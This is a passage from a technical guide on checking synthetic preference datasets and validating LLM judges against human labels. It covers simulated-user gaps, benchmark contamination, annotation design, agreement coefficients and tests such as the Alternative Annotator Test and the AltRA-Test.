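Asking people whether prompts look real is a much weaker test of coverage, because a dataset made up entirely of plausible coding questions would pass. Chalkidis gave three people 120 sets of three prompts, each containing a real prompt, one made from a template and one written by Claude Opus 4.8, all matched on topic, purpose and political stance. The annotators ranked the prompts in each set by how likely a person was to have typed them, with ties allowed. The mean rank was 1.25 for real prompts, 1.26 for the model's and 1.53 for templates. The model had detailed instructions and real prompts as examples, so the result shows what careful generation can achieve. But the ranking could not detect differences in coverage, because matching the prompts had already removed them.

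Chalkidis also found that three language models ranked the AI-written prompts as more realistic than the real ones, with mean ranks of 1.56 and 1.71, so a model's realism ranking is a poor substitute for comparison with real data. Human annotators found the purpose and stance of the AI-written prompts easier to identify. Chalkidis needed clear prompts to measure political stance, but in a preference dataset, unusual clarity could mean that the vague requests of real users are missing.

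### Simulated users

The most detailed comparison so far concerns whole conversations. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators, which are language models that play the part of the user. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted what each user wanted, and gave that goal to a simulator, which then talked to a fixed assistant. Another model described how the real or simulated user behaved: how they phrased requests, gave context, reacted to answers and so on. Mehri and colleagues sorted embeddings of these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the real and simulated shares, $P$ and $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

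$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c\log\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c\log\frac{Q_c}{M_c}, \qquad M_c = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_c+Q_c)$$

It is zero when the shares are identical. As a baseline, they compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Source of the user's messages | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
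| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on WildChat | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, mixed at random | 0.226 | 0.459 |

Even the best simulators were many times further from real users than real users were from each other. A linear classifier using the embedded descriptions distinguished real users from simulated ones with 90.9% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce terse, businesslike and commanding users, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that are rare among real users.

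When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw conversations instead of the behaviour descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users. The simulators were given real users' goals, so their conversations shared subjects and vocabulary with the real ones, whether or not the behaviour was similar. An audit that compares only prompt embeddings may therefore miss a large difference between how real and simulated users ask. A language model wrote the behaviour descriptions and could have introduced distortions. But when 15 people saw three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, they picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time, so the clusters correspond to differences that people recognise.

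The gap would probably be smaller in a dataset of single prompts like the invented one. Simulators matched real users fairly closely in what they requested and the context they gave, but less closely in style and in how they carried on a conversation. Mixing simulators helped only when they behaved differently. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma 4 31B, which behaves similarly, raised the coding divergence from 0.297 for Gemma alone to 0.346. Many of the 24 simulators resembled one another, so adding a second prompt writer doesn't guarantee more variety.

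### Overlap with test questions

A prompt set can also contain questions from a benchmark, in which case the trained model's score on that benchmark will overstate its ability. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates of test questions. A semantic duplicate is worded differently from the test question, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question too. The search covered all the later-stage data, including the preference dataset, and 1% of the pretraining text. It found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The MBPP figure is less alarming because many of the exercises, such as flattening a nested list, are so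 elementary that any large collection of code will include them.

Word matching removes little of this kind of overlap. No standard method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all of them together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Even exact copies can be missed. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

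Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 training items in 10,000 are semantic duplicates. When they included reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, in training data at that rate, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on other MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the data. In a run with more duplicates, accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, and training on texts that were only similar gave almost no gain. These experiments trained models on worked solutions, and no one has measured how much preference labels on the same questions would inflate a score.

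At a rate of 4 in 10,000, the invented dataset would contain about 20 such prompts. Reading 500 prompts at random, as the developers did to check quality, would miss all of them 82% of the time. The developers need to start from the test questions instead, retrieving the prompts with the closest embeddings to each question and having a person or a model decide whether solving one would solve the other. Spiesberger and colleagues checked the 100 closest matches in each training dataset. The single closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of CodeForces problems.

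### Reweighting the set or changing the prompts

The cheapest repair for the topic gap is to reweight the pairs. The developers multiply each pair's term in the training loss by the real share of its topic divided by the synthetic share. Coding pairs get a weight of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, writing pairs stay at 1, and advice pairs get 0.25/0.05, or 5. The weighted shares then match real use exactly, but the dataset becomes less informative. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted pairs that would produce an average with the same random error:

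$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{50{,}000^2}{93{,}333} \approx 26{,}800$$

That is about 54% of the original 50,000. The loss comes from the 2,500 advice pairs, which now carry a quarter of the total weight, so each mislabelled one does five times as much harm. Capping the weight at 3 would keep the effective sample at 76%, but advice would make up only 17% of the weighted data. The formula assumes pairs on every topic are equally noisy and is only a rough guide to how well a model will train.

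If the synthetic set had no advice prompts, reweighting couldn't add any, and if its advice prompts are all about careers, giving them five times the weight won't add other topics. Apart from price, the main advantage of reweighting is privacy. The developers need only three percentages from their users' conversations, and none of the text enters the training data.

Replacing 10,000 coding prompts with 10,000 new advice prompts would also match the real shares, and would keep all 50,000 pairs at full weight. The new prompts need answers and labels, though AI labels would cost less than $100 at the price Lambert gives. The same model, given the same instructions, may write 10,000 more prompts about careers. Zhu, Xu and colleagues address this by giving a model a web document and having it imagine a user with a reason to ask something about it, then write that user's request. The documents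 bring in a wide range of subjects, but the resulting prompts can be far more complete than what most people type, and the method discards those that score low on criteria such as specificity. Giving the model real prompts as examples, as Chalkidis did, should help with style, but the developers then have to check that the model has not copied private details from them.

The third option is to rewrite real prompts so that they no longer identify anyone. As the forum messages showed, this keeps the subjects and much of the variety of real use, provided the rewriting model doesn't also correct the spelling and clarify the vague phrasing. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues tested how well Gemini 1.5 Pro removes personal information, using more than 20,000 sentences with planted details such as identity numbers. It removed 99% of these details, compared with 53% for a commercial detection service,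 and removed fewer harmless numbers. In a separate test with invented companies, a model trained on the rewritten data correctly answered 25% of questions about public facts and none about private facts. A model trained on the raw data correctly answered 32% of the public questions and 26% of the private ones.

Those results are encouraging, but the same model wrote the test sentences and did the rewriting, and real disclosures are messier than planted numbers. Personal advice is the hardest case, because a prompt about a rare illness, a recent divorce and a job in a small town may identify its author without containing a name or a number. Rewriting also lacks the formal guarantee of differential privacy, a family of methods that add noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect the result. But differential privacy does not protect a secret that appears in many people's messages,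 as Jiang, Araújo and colleagues point out. Their method can need about a third as much computation as training a model on the same data in the worst case, although they found that a small model with some extra training worked as well as the large one.

For the invented dataset, the developers would do best to rewrite advice prompts from users who have agreed to it, have people check a sample for anything identifying, and fill the remaining gap with new synthetic prompts. They will also need more human labels, because the 600 pairs in the reference sample came from the original mix and only about 30 of them concern personal advice. That is too few to judge the AI labels on a topic that makes up a quarter of what users ask.

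## Collecting human labels to check against

The developers check the judge against a reference sample of 600 pairs, each labeled by three people, so a mistake in choosing the pairs or the people affects every later check.

### Drawing the pairs

A sample of 600 pairs can represent all 50,000 if the developers select it at random from the whole dataset. If they instead pick the pairs on which the judge was most confident, they will probably find high agreement, because those pairs tend to be easy.

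Suppose the judge matches the human majority on 78% of 600 randomly chosen pairs. By the same formula as for the reviewed prompts, the 95% margin of error is 3.3 percentage points. A topic that makes up a tenth of the dataset contributes only about 60 of those pairs, which raises its margin to 10.5 points, so the judge's agreement with people on that topic could be anywhere from about 68% to 88%. A margin of five points requires about 264 pairs from the topic, whether it makes up a tenth or a hundredth of the dataset.

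Small groups therefore need stratified sampling, in which the developers divide the dataset into groups and draw a chosen number from each. Personal advice supplies only about 30 of the 600 pairs, so they draw another 240 at random from that topic. Suppose the judge matches people on 59% of advice pairs and 79% of the rest. A plain average over all 840 pairs gives 73%, which is too low for the dataset because advice is now heavily over-represented. Weighting each group by its share of the dataset gives

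$$0.95 \times 79\% + 0.05 \times 59\% = 78\%$$

A quarter of real requests are for advice, and with those weights the figure is 74%. The earlier figure is correct for the dataset, but 74% is how the judge would do on what users ask.

### How many people per pair

The developers could use their 1,800 human labels in several ways. Define the better answer as the one a very large panel would choose, and suppose each person independently picks it 80% of the time and the judge picks it 85% of the time.

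| Labels per pair | Pairs | Human majority is right | Judge matches the majority | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 80% | 71% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 600 | 90% | 78% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 360 | 94% | 81% | 4.1 |

Collecting one label per pair gives the narrowest margin of error, but the measured agreement rate understates the AI judge's accuracy because most human mistakes count as disagreements. The developers also can't see how often people disagree with each other. Three labels per pair is a reasonable compromise.

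Some researchers recommend many more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible. In the simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), the best number ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the dataset and the measure. Both papers study how to tell two models apart, and many raters helped most with measures that compare the whole spread of opinion. Extra raters are therefore more useful for contested advice than for code.

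Pandita and colleagues also found that analysts overstate their certainty when they ignore that one person labels many items. In one dataset, the same people rated comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of labels needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

A standard correction divides the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of pairs that each group of labellers handles and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use it for raters who share working conditions. If 20 trios each label 30 pairs and $\rho$ is 0.05, the 600 pairs are equivalent to about 245 independent ones, and the margin grows from 3.3 to 5.2 points. If 60 trios each label 10 pairs instead, the margin is 4.0 points. The developers should spread the work over many people and store an identifier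 for each, since they can't estimate $\rho$ without the identifiers.

### Hiding the judge's verdict

Labellers should see the prompt and the two answers in random order, without model names, the judge's verdict or other people's labels. Their labels are not an independent check on the judge if they are shown its choice and asked to correct it, even though that method looks efficient.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how AI suggestions affect human labels in a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators, who tagged quotes from community conversations with themes. Without suggestions, the majority labels of five people overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap was 81–87%, even when they were told that the suggestions came from an AI. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from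 0.47 to 0.79 when the same GPT-4 labels were scored against the assisted human labels instead of the unassisted ones. The suggestions didn't make the annotators faster. The themes were open to interpretation and the annotators were crowdworkers, so specialists with clear criteria might be less influenced by the suggestions.

The effect also appeared among trained assessors. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had people judge whether cited passages supported sentences in AI-written answers. Their labels matched GPT-4o's exactly in 56% of cases when they worked from scratch and in 72% when they saw its label. The two conditions covered different topics, which may explain part of the gap. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 cases, who agreed more with GPT-4o than with the first assessors. Some people who deferred to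 the model may therefore have been right, but nobody can measure how often from labels given after seeing its answer.

Seeing other people's labels can influence labelers in a similar way. Experts rated machine-written summaries for the SummEval benchmark in two rounds, and in the second they could see each other's earlier scores. Their agreement coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.71 (Narayanan, 2026, *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*). The experts may have corrected real mistakes, but the second-round scores were no longer independent opinions.

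In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, annotators see the model's output only after they have recorded their own judgement. This is a good compromise, as the model did catch things they had overlooked, such as a remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. For a reference sample, developers should measure agreement using the first labels and can use the revised ones to repair the data.

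Blinding has a drawback. As Dietz (2026) describes in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, people who must give a long answer a single verdict without support get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go. Dietz has experts first list the points that a good answer should contain, then has a model look for those points in each answer. The first step suits a reference sample, but the second would put a model's mistakes back into the labels meant to expose them.

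### When the labellers use AI themselves

Hiding the judge's verdict from labellers achieves little if they ask a chatbot for one. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media. Such projects can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the contractors said others had lost their jobs for using AI in work meant to supply human judgement. Mercor, which employs some of these contractors, said it forbids the practice and removes anyone it catches. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer.

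These accounts are anonymous and don't show how often this happens. A survey of 155 researchers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen responses they believed a model had written. More experienced researchers reported this more often, which suggests some of the others had missed it.

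Labellers who use AI bias the audit in the judge's favour. In the table above, a single person matches the judge on 71% of pairs. If one labeller in five copies the choice of a chatbot that matches the judge on 90%, average agreement rises to about 75%. That four-point rise is larger than the 2.1-point margin of error for 1,800 single labels.

Catching this is harder for preference labels than for written answers, because a click leaves no writing to examine. The researchers in the survey relied mostly on writing style and suspiciously fast work. The internal guidelines that Cox obtained tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of using AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. For preference labels, one useful sign is that a person agrees with the judge far more often than with other labellers, though a careful expert could show the same pattern. *Observational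 Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) disabled copying and pasting for its crowdworkers, which slows cheating but doesn't stop anyone with a second screen. With only 600 pairs to label, the developers can probably afford supervised sessions.

### People who contradict themselves

Honest labellers can still give answers that mean little. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same content more than once. In PRISM, the source of the South African president example, one annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. When two PluriHarms prompts meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed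 by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The verdict therefore depends on which annotators the developers keep, but this doesn't show that the filtered verdict is better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated content as 13 points more harmful on average. They conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to rate more permissively, so their inconsistency is not just noise. The scale might explain some of this, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

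They also found that annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers have to measure it because they can't screen for it in advance. In the invented dataset, each labeller could see a tenth of their pairs again a few days later, with the answers swapped. That adds 180 labels, or at least $180 at the price Lambert gives. A "no real difference" button would also help, because survey researchers have long found that people without an opinion will invent one if they have to answer. Choosing between two answers is often easier than placing a prompt on a 100-point scale, so labellers may be more consistent in the repeat test than these figures suggest.

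The test catches only unstable judgements. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" will pass it every time.

Strain on raters may be another source of consistent error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that people who work under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing such an answer by $\delta$, the average shift is $f\delta$. With their illustrative values of $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, the shift is three percentage points, about the same as the sampling margin on 600 pairs.

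They have no direct evidence that this happens to preference raters. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and the values of $f$ and $\delta$ are assumptions. But the hypothesis is easy to test if the developers keep timestamps and labeller identifiers. They can check whether choices on comparable pairs change over a session or after a run of distressing prompts. Stable choices would be evidence against the hypothesis.

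### Different panels, different results

Even a careful, consistent panel may measure something other than what the developers want. Narayanan compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 SummEval summaries on four qualities. The judge's scores correlated 0.43–0.61 with the average ratings of three experts and 0.03–0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

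As judge models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, their average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while their correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero. The crowdworkers weren't clicking at random, since each one's ratings correlated about 0.62 with the average of the other four. A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either, because the experts' own ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge did.

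The ratings offer a clue. The experts' scores depended partly on which of 16 systems had written a summary, while the crowd's scores depended on which news article the summary covered and hardly at all on the system. If crowdworkers were mostly reacting to the article, their labels would be nearly useless for a preference pair, where both answers respond to the same prompt. Narayanan does not identify the cause, and this is a single dataset in which the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, because only the experts had a second round. But the standard check, reliability, did not reveal the problem, since it was high for both panels. Reliability measures whether raters agree with each other, not whether they are rating the right thing.

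In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 165 crowdworkers labelled texts from published studies and agreed less with the original human coders than language models did. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional team labelled whether later papers had answered 90 research questions. Their agreement coefficient was only 0.17, and the professionals' labels were closer to the models'. The paper attributes the low agreement partly to the instructions, which did not specify how sceptical a reader should be before calling a question resolved. It concludes that no judge can be validated against such labels.

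Experts may agree with models because both are right, or because both have absorbed the same conventions about good writing. These results therefore don't show that the panel closest to the judge is the best one. Concluding that would assume the judge is right, which the audit is supposed to test.

### Errors that people share with the judge

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when developers treat imperfect human labels as the truth, they measure how well the judge matches the labellers, not how often it is right. They can correct for this if they know the human error rate and if human and AI errors are independent. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy and $h$ the accuracy of the human majority. With two answers to choose from, independent errors give

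$$\text{agreement} = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

With 78% agreement and $h = 0.9$, the judge's accuracy is 85% if its errors are independent of people's. It is only 68% if the judge also errs on every pair that people get wrong, and 88% if the two never err on the same pair. Shared errors are a realistic worry, since both people and the GPT-4 judge favoured longer answers in *AlpacaEval*.

More labels from similar people don't resolve this. Suppose a label has an even chance of being right, and three reviewers, each right 80% of the time, approve it. If their errors are independent, the odds that it is right rise to 64 to 1. If all three would have approved it anyway because it favors the longer answer, the odds are still even. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that when reviewers share a persistent bias, the usual calculation can give a wrong label a probability arbitrarily close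 to 1 of being right. Their method tracks correctness and shared bias together, and sometimes requests a fresh label instead of another review of the existing one. It reduced expected losses by a modest 4.65% on average compared with a method that tracked the two separately.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure how far reference labels share the judges' errors. The model behind the estimator writes the score from judge $j$ and the score from reference set $k$ as

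$$J_j = t + c + e_j, \qquad A_k = t + \lambda_k c + u_k$$

where $t$ is true quality, $c$ is the error that all the judges share, and $e_j$ and $u_k$ are independent errors. A clean reference set has $\lambda_k = 0$. With at least two judges and two reference sets, the covariances between their scores determine how much of the variation is quality:

$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{KP - M_1M_2}{K + P - M_1 - M_2}$$

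Here $K$ is the covariance between two judges, $P$ is the covariance between the two reference sets, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are each set's covariance with the judges. For example, $K = 1.8$, $P = 1.15$, $M_1 = 1.2$ and $M_2 = 1.6$ give a quality variance of 1. The judges' shared error then has variance 0.8. The first reference set contains a quarter of that error, and the second contains three quarters.

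A method that wrongly assumes one set is clean can underestimate how strongly the other set's errors correlate with the judges' shared error. In simulations, the true correlation for the second set was 0.5. As the supposedly clean set's own correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the method's estimate for the second set fell from 0.50 to about zero, while Sunkavalli's estimator stayed at 0.50.

In its current form, the estimator has not yet worked on a real panel. It assumes that every judge responds equally strongly to quality and to the shared error, and a preliminary test checks for signs that this is false. Sunkavalli tried two real panels, three people rating stories and six language models grading answers, and both failed the test. Run anyway on the six models, with artificial reference sets whose true correlations were 0, 0.4 and 0.7, the estimator returned 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of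 which is impossible for a correlation. The method also can't recover the correlation when every score is a rank or category, so it can't be used on the plain better-or-worse labels in a preference dataset.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

Until such a method works, the best protection is a reference whose errors have different causes from the judge's. For many coding pairs, the developers can run both programs. For factual questions, a labeller can look up the answer instead of relying on which reply sounds more confident. These checks also give an estimate of $h$ for those topics, though the estimate won't apply to personal advice.

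Advice has no such test, so choosing a panel means deciding whom the policy should serve. A counsellor may prefer an answer that asks a difficult question, while the person who wrote the prompt may prefer a comforting one. The developers could have counsellors and ordinary users label the same 100 advice pairs and keep the two sets separate. If the groups disagree, averaging their labels would produce a standard that neither group holds. The developers then have to choose one group's standard or use different standards for different requests, and they should write down that choice before they see which group agrees with the judge.

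## Testing whether AI labels can replace human ones

In the invented dataset, the judge and the human majority choose the same answer on 468 of the 600 pairs in the reference sample (78%). Whether that is good depends on how often people agree with each other and how often two labellers would match by chance.

### Agreement between people as the ceiling

Suppose the 600 pairs divide like this:

| | Judge sides with the majority | Judge sides against it | Total |
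|---|---|---|---|
| All three people agree | 290 | 68 | 358 |
| Two people against one | 178 | 64 | 242 |
| Total | 468 | 132 | 600 |

Two people from the same trio agree 73% of the time. They always agree on the 358 unanimous pairs, and on each of the other 242, two people chosen at random from the three have a one in three chance of agreeing. (If each person had an 80% chance of being right on every pair, the figure would be 68%. It is higher because some pairs are easier than others.) The judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 72% of the time, almost as often as people agree with each other. A developer who required 90% agreement would be holding the judge to a standard that people don't meet.

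Comparing the judge's 78% agreement with the majority of three people to the 73% agreement between individual people would make the judge look too good, because a majority is less noisy than one person. A person matches the majority of their own trio 87% of the time, but that figure is inflated because their own vote counts toward the majority.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) report agreement rates for MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations and could declare a tie. Two experts agreed 66% of the time, and GPT-4o matched the expert majority 68% of the time. GPT-4o's rate is well below 100%, but it is respectable given how often the experts agreed with each other.

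### Subtracting chance

Cohen's kappa is an agreement coefficient for two labellers. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the invented dataset, the judge prefers model A's answer in 65% of pairs and the human majority prefers it in 57%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would still match with probability

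$$p_e = 0.65 \times 0.57 + 0.35 \times 0.43 = 0.521$$

so kappa is $(0.78 - 0.521)/(1 - 0.521) = 0.54$. The judge gets a little over half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With 600 pairs, the 95% range is roughly 0.47 to 0.61.

Kappa depends on how the developers record the labels. If they record "first answer" or "second answer" instead of "model A" or "model B", and the order is random, each option wins about half the time. Chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.56, even though the verdicts are the same. Lopsided data has a larger effect. If people and the judge each preferred model A 90% of the time and agreed on 90% of pairs, kappa would be only 0.44, because chance would produce 82% agreement. Kappas from datasets with very different balances are therefore hard to compare.

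Kappa between a model and a person also needs to be compared with kappa between two people. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), three people and a language model labelled 58 items from an analysis of another model's internal activity. The average kappa was 0.44 between the model and a person and 0.29 between two people. The model therefore did well by comparison, though many readers would call 0.44 mediocre on its own. But agreement between people was so low that the task may be vague or very difficult.

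Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of labellers. It also copes with missing labels, and with graded ones such as "slightly better" and "much better", where some disagreements are worse than others. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same pair and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled across pairs. In the reference sample, two people disagree 27% of the time. Model A received 57% of the 1,800 human labels, so two labels drawn at random would disagree $2 \times 0.57 \times 0.43$, or 49%, of the time. The human alpha is $1 - 0.27/0.49$, or 0.45.

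### Leaving out one person at a time

These coefficients measure agreement but don't set a threshold for how much is enough. Calderon and colleagues proposed the Alternative Annotator Test, which compares AI labels with human ones and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the AI can replace human annotators. It requires at least three people, preferably experts, who have labelled many of the same items.

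The developers leave out one person, $j$. For each pair, they count how many of the remaining people agree with the judge and how many agree with the person they left out. The judge earns a point if its count is at least as high as the person's. The person earns a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's, so a tie gives both a point. Write $\rho_j^f$ for the judge's average over all pairs and $\rho_j^h$ for the person's. The judge beats person $j$ if a one-sided t-test supports

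$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ allows for AI labels being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The developers repeat this for each person and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the same three people, all about equally reliable, had labelled all 600 invented pairs. The judge loses to the person left out only on the 68 pairs where all three people agree and the judge disagrees, so its score is 89%. The person loses only when the judge and the other two people agree with each other but not with them, which happens on about 59 pairs, for a score of 90%. The gap of 1.4 points is well within the 10-point allowance, so the judge counts as beating all three people and passes.

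The 89% is less impressive than it sounds, because ties are so common with two options and three people that a coin toss would score 70%. The coin would still fail the test, because the person would score 93% against it.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applied the test to a task close to preference labelling. Three graduate students and a Gemini 3 Flash judge each compared 50 pairs of descriptions in random order. The judge scored 0.897 on average and the students 0.885, and the judge beat all three students with $\varepsilon = 0.15$. On another task in the same paper, a smaller model had a wider lead, 0.89 to 0.81, but beat only two of the three students. Both results count as passes, but neither shows that the judge is better than the students, because the allowance $\varepsilon$ lets a slightly worse judge pass.

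On MT-Bench, none of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried beat a single expert in the main experiment, even with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and even though GPT-4o reached 68% agreement. The dataset has only 120 items, but when the researchers resampled it at different sizes, using more items didn't produce a pass. The models are now old, so the result mainly shows that agreement close to the human ceiling doesn't guarantee a pass.

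The result depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset when $\varepsilon$ was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3. Developers should choose the value before they see the judge's labels. They should also report the human agreement coefficient, because a judge passes more easily when the human annotators are careless.

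A bad judge can also pass the test when one label is much more common than the others. In one part of SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries, the experts' majority score was 5 out of 5 for 89% of summaries, so a judge that answered "5" every time would have passed. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. A preference dataset has the same problem when one model's answers almost always win, though 57% is far below that level.

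For the invented dataset, the main obstacle is that each person may label too few pairs. The t-test needs about 30 items per person, but if 60 trios share the work, each person labels only ten pairs.

### Putting the judge on the panel

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this obstacle. Their test needs at least three human labels per item but doesn't need to know who gave them. It measures what happens to agreement on a panel of three people when the judge takes one of the seats:

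1. Draw 600 pairs at random from the 600, with replacement, so that some pairs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take three human labels for each drawn pair, choosing at random if there are more.
3. Make a second version of each trio in which the judge's label replaces one human label at random.
4. Compute alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add a margin.
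6. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that only 5% of the results fall below. The judge passes if this 5% quantile is above zero.

The margin for a panel of $k$ labels is

$$\varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1 - \alpha_h)$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the human alpha and $c$ is the largest proportional rise in disagreement that the developers will accept. The factor $k_c/k$ shrinks the margin on larger panels, where one replaced label makes less difference. Omar and colleagues calibrated $c = 0.1$ for panels of three, so here the factor is 1.

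In the invented dataset, the human alpha is 0.45 and the mixed alpha is 0.42. The adjusted gap is

$$(0.42 - 0.45) + 0.1 \times (1 - 0.45) = +0.025$$

The drop in agreement is smaller than the margin, but the judge passes only if the adjusted gap's 5% quantile is also above zero. With the counts in the table, the adjusted gap has a standard error of about 0.027, which puts the quantile near $0.025 - 1.645 \times 0.027$, or −0.02, so the judge fails. If the gap stayed the same, the sample would need roughly 2,000 pairs for the quantile to reach zero. With 600 pairs, the test can't rule out an unacceptable loss of agreement, but it also doesn't show that the judge is worse than a typical person by more than the margin.

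The same labels passed the Alternative Annotator Test with an allowance of 0.1. The verdicts differ mostly because that allowance is more lenient. For these 600 pairs, it is equivalent to a fall in alpha of about 0.14, while the AltRA-Test's margin is 0.055. The tests also disagree on real data. On datasets where both could be run, Omar and colleagues found that they agreed in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset of irony labels, nine judges passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. On DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed the AltRA-Test and nine passed the Alternative Annotator Test. Without known right answers, nobody can say which verdicts were correct.

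### How judges have performed

Simulations do have known right answers. In Omar and colleagues' main simulations, with four possible labels and 200 items, judges less noisy than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, while noisier judges passed about 1% of the time. The results barely changed when each simulated person labelled only a few items, even if they had their own biases. With two possible labels, as in most preference datasets, the less noisy judges passed only 82% of the time, because chance agreement is high and differences in accuracy are harder to detect.

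Omar and colleagues then tested 18 judges on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some judges can't process every medium, so there were 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, 71 passed. The number rose to 95 when each judge used its best of up to five prompting methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. The 95 is probably a little too high, since trying several prompts on the same items gives a judge several chances to pass by luck. Developers can avoid this problem by tuning the judge's prompt on separate pairs and running the test once.

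One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, contains photographs with known labels, so the test's verdicts could be checked. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. This is good evidence that the test works on tasks with a right answer, but recognising what is in a photograph is very different from choosing between two pieces of advice.

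The results for preference data are less encouraging, and the main reason is the human labels.

| Dataset | What people compared | Human alpha | Highest mixed alpha, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Text answers | 0.28 | 0.33 |
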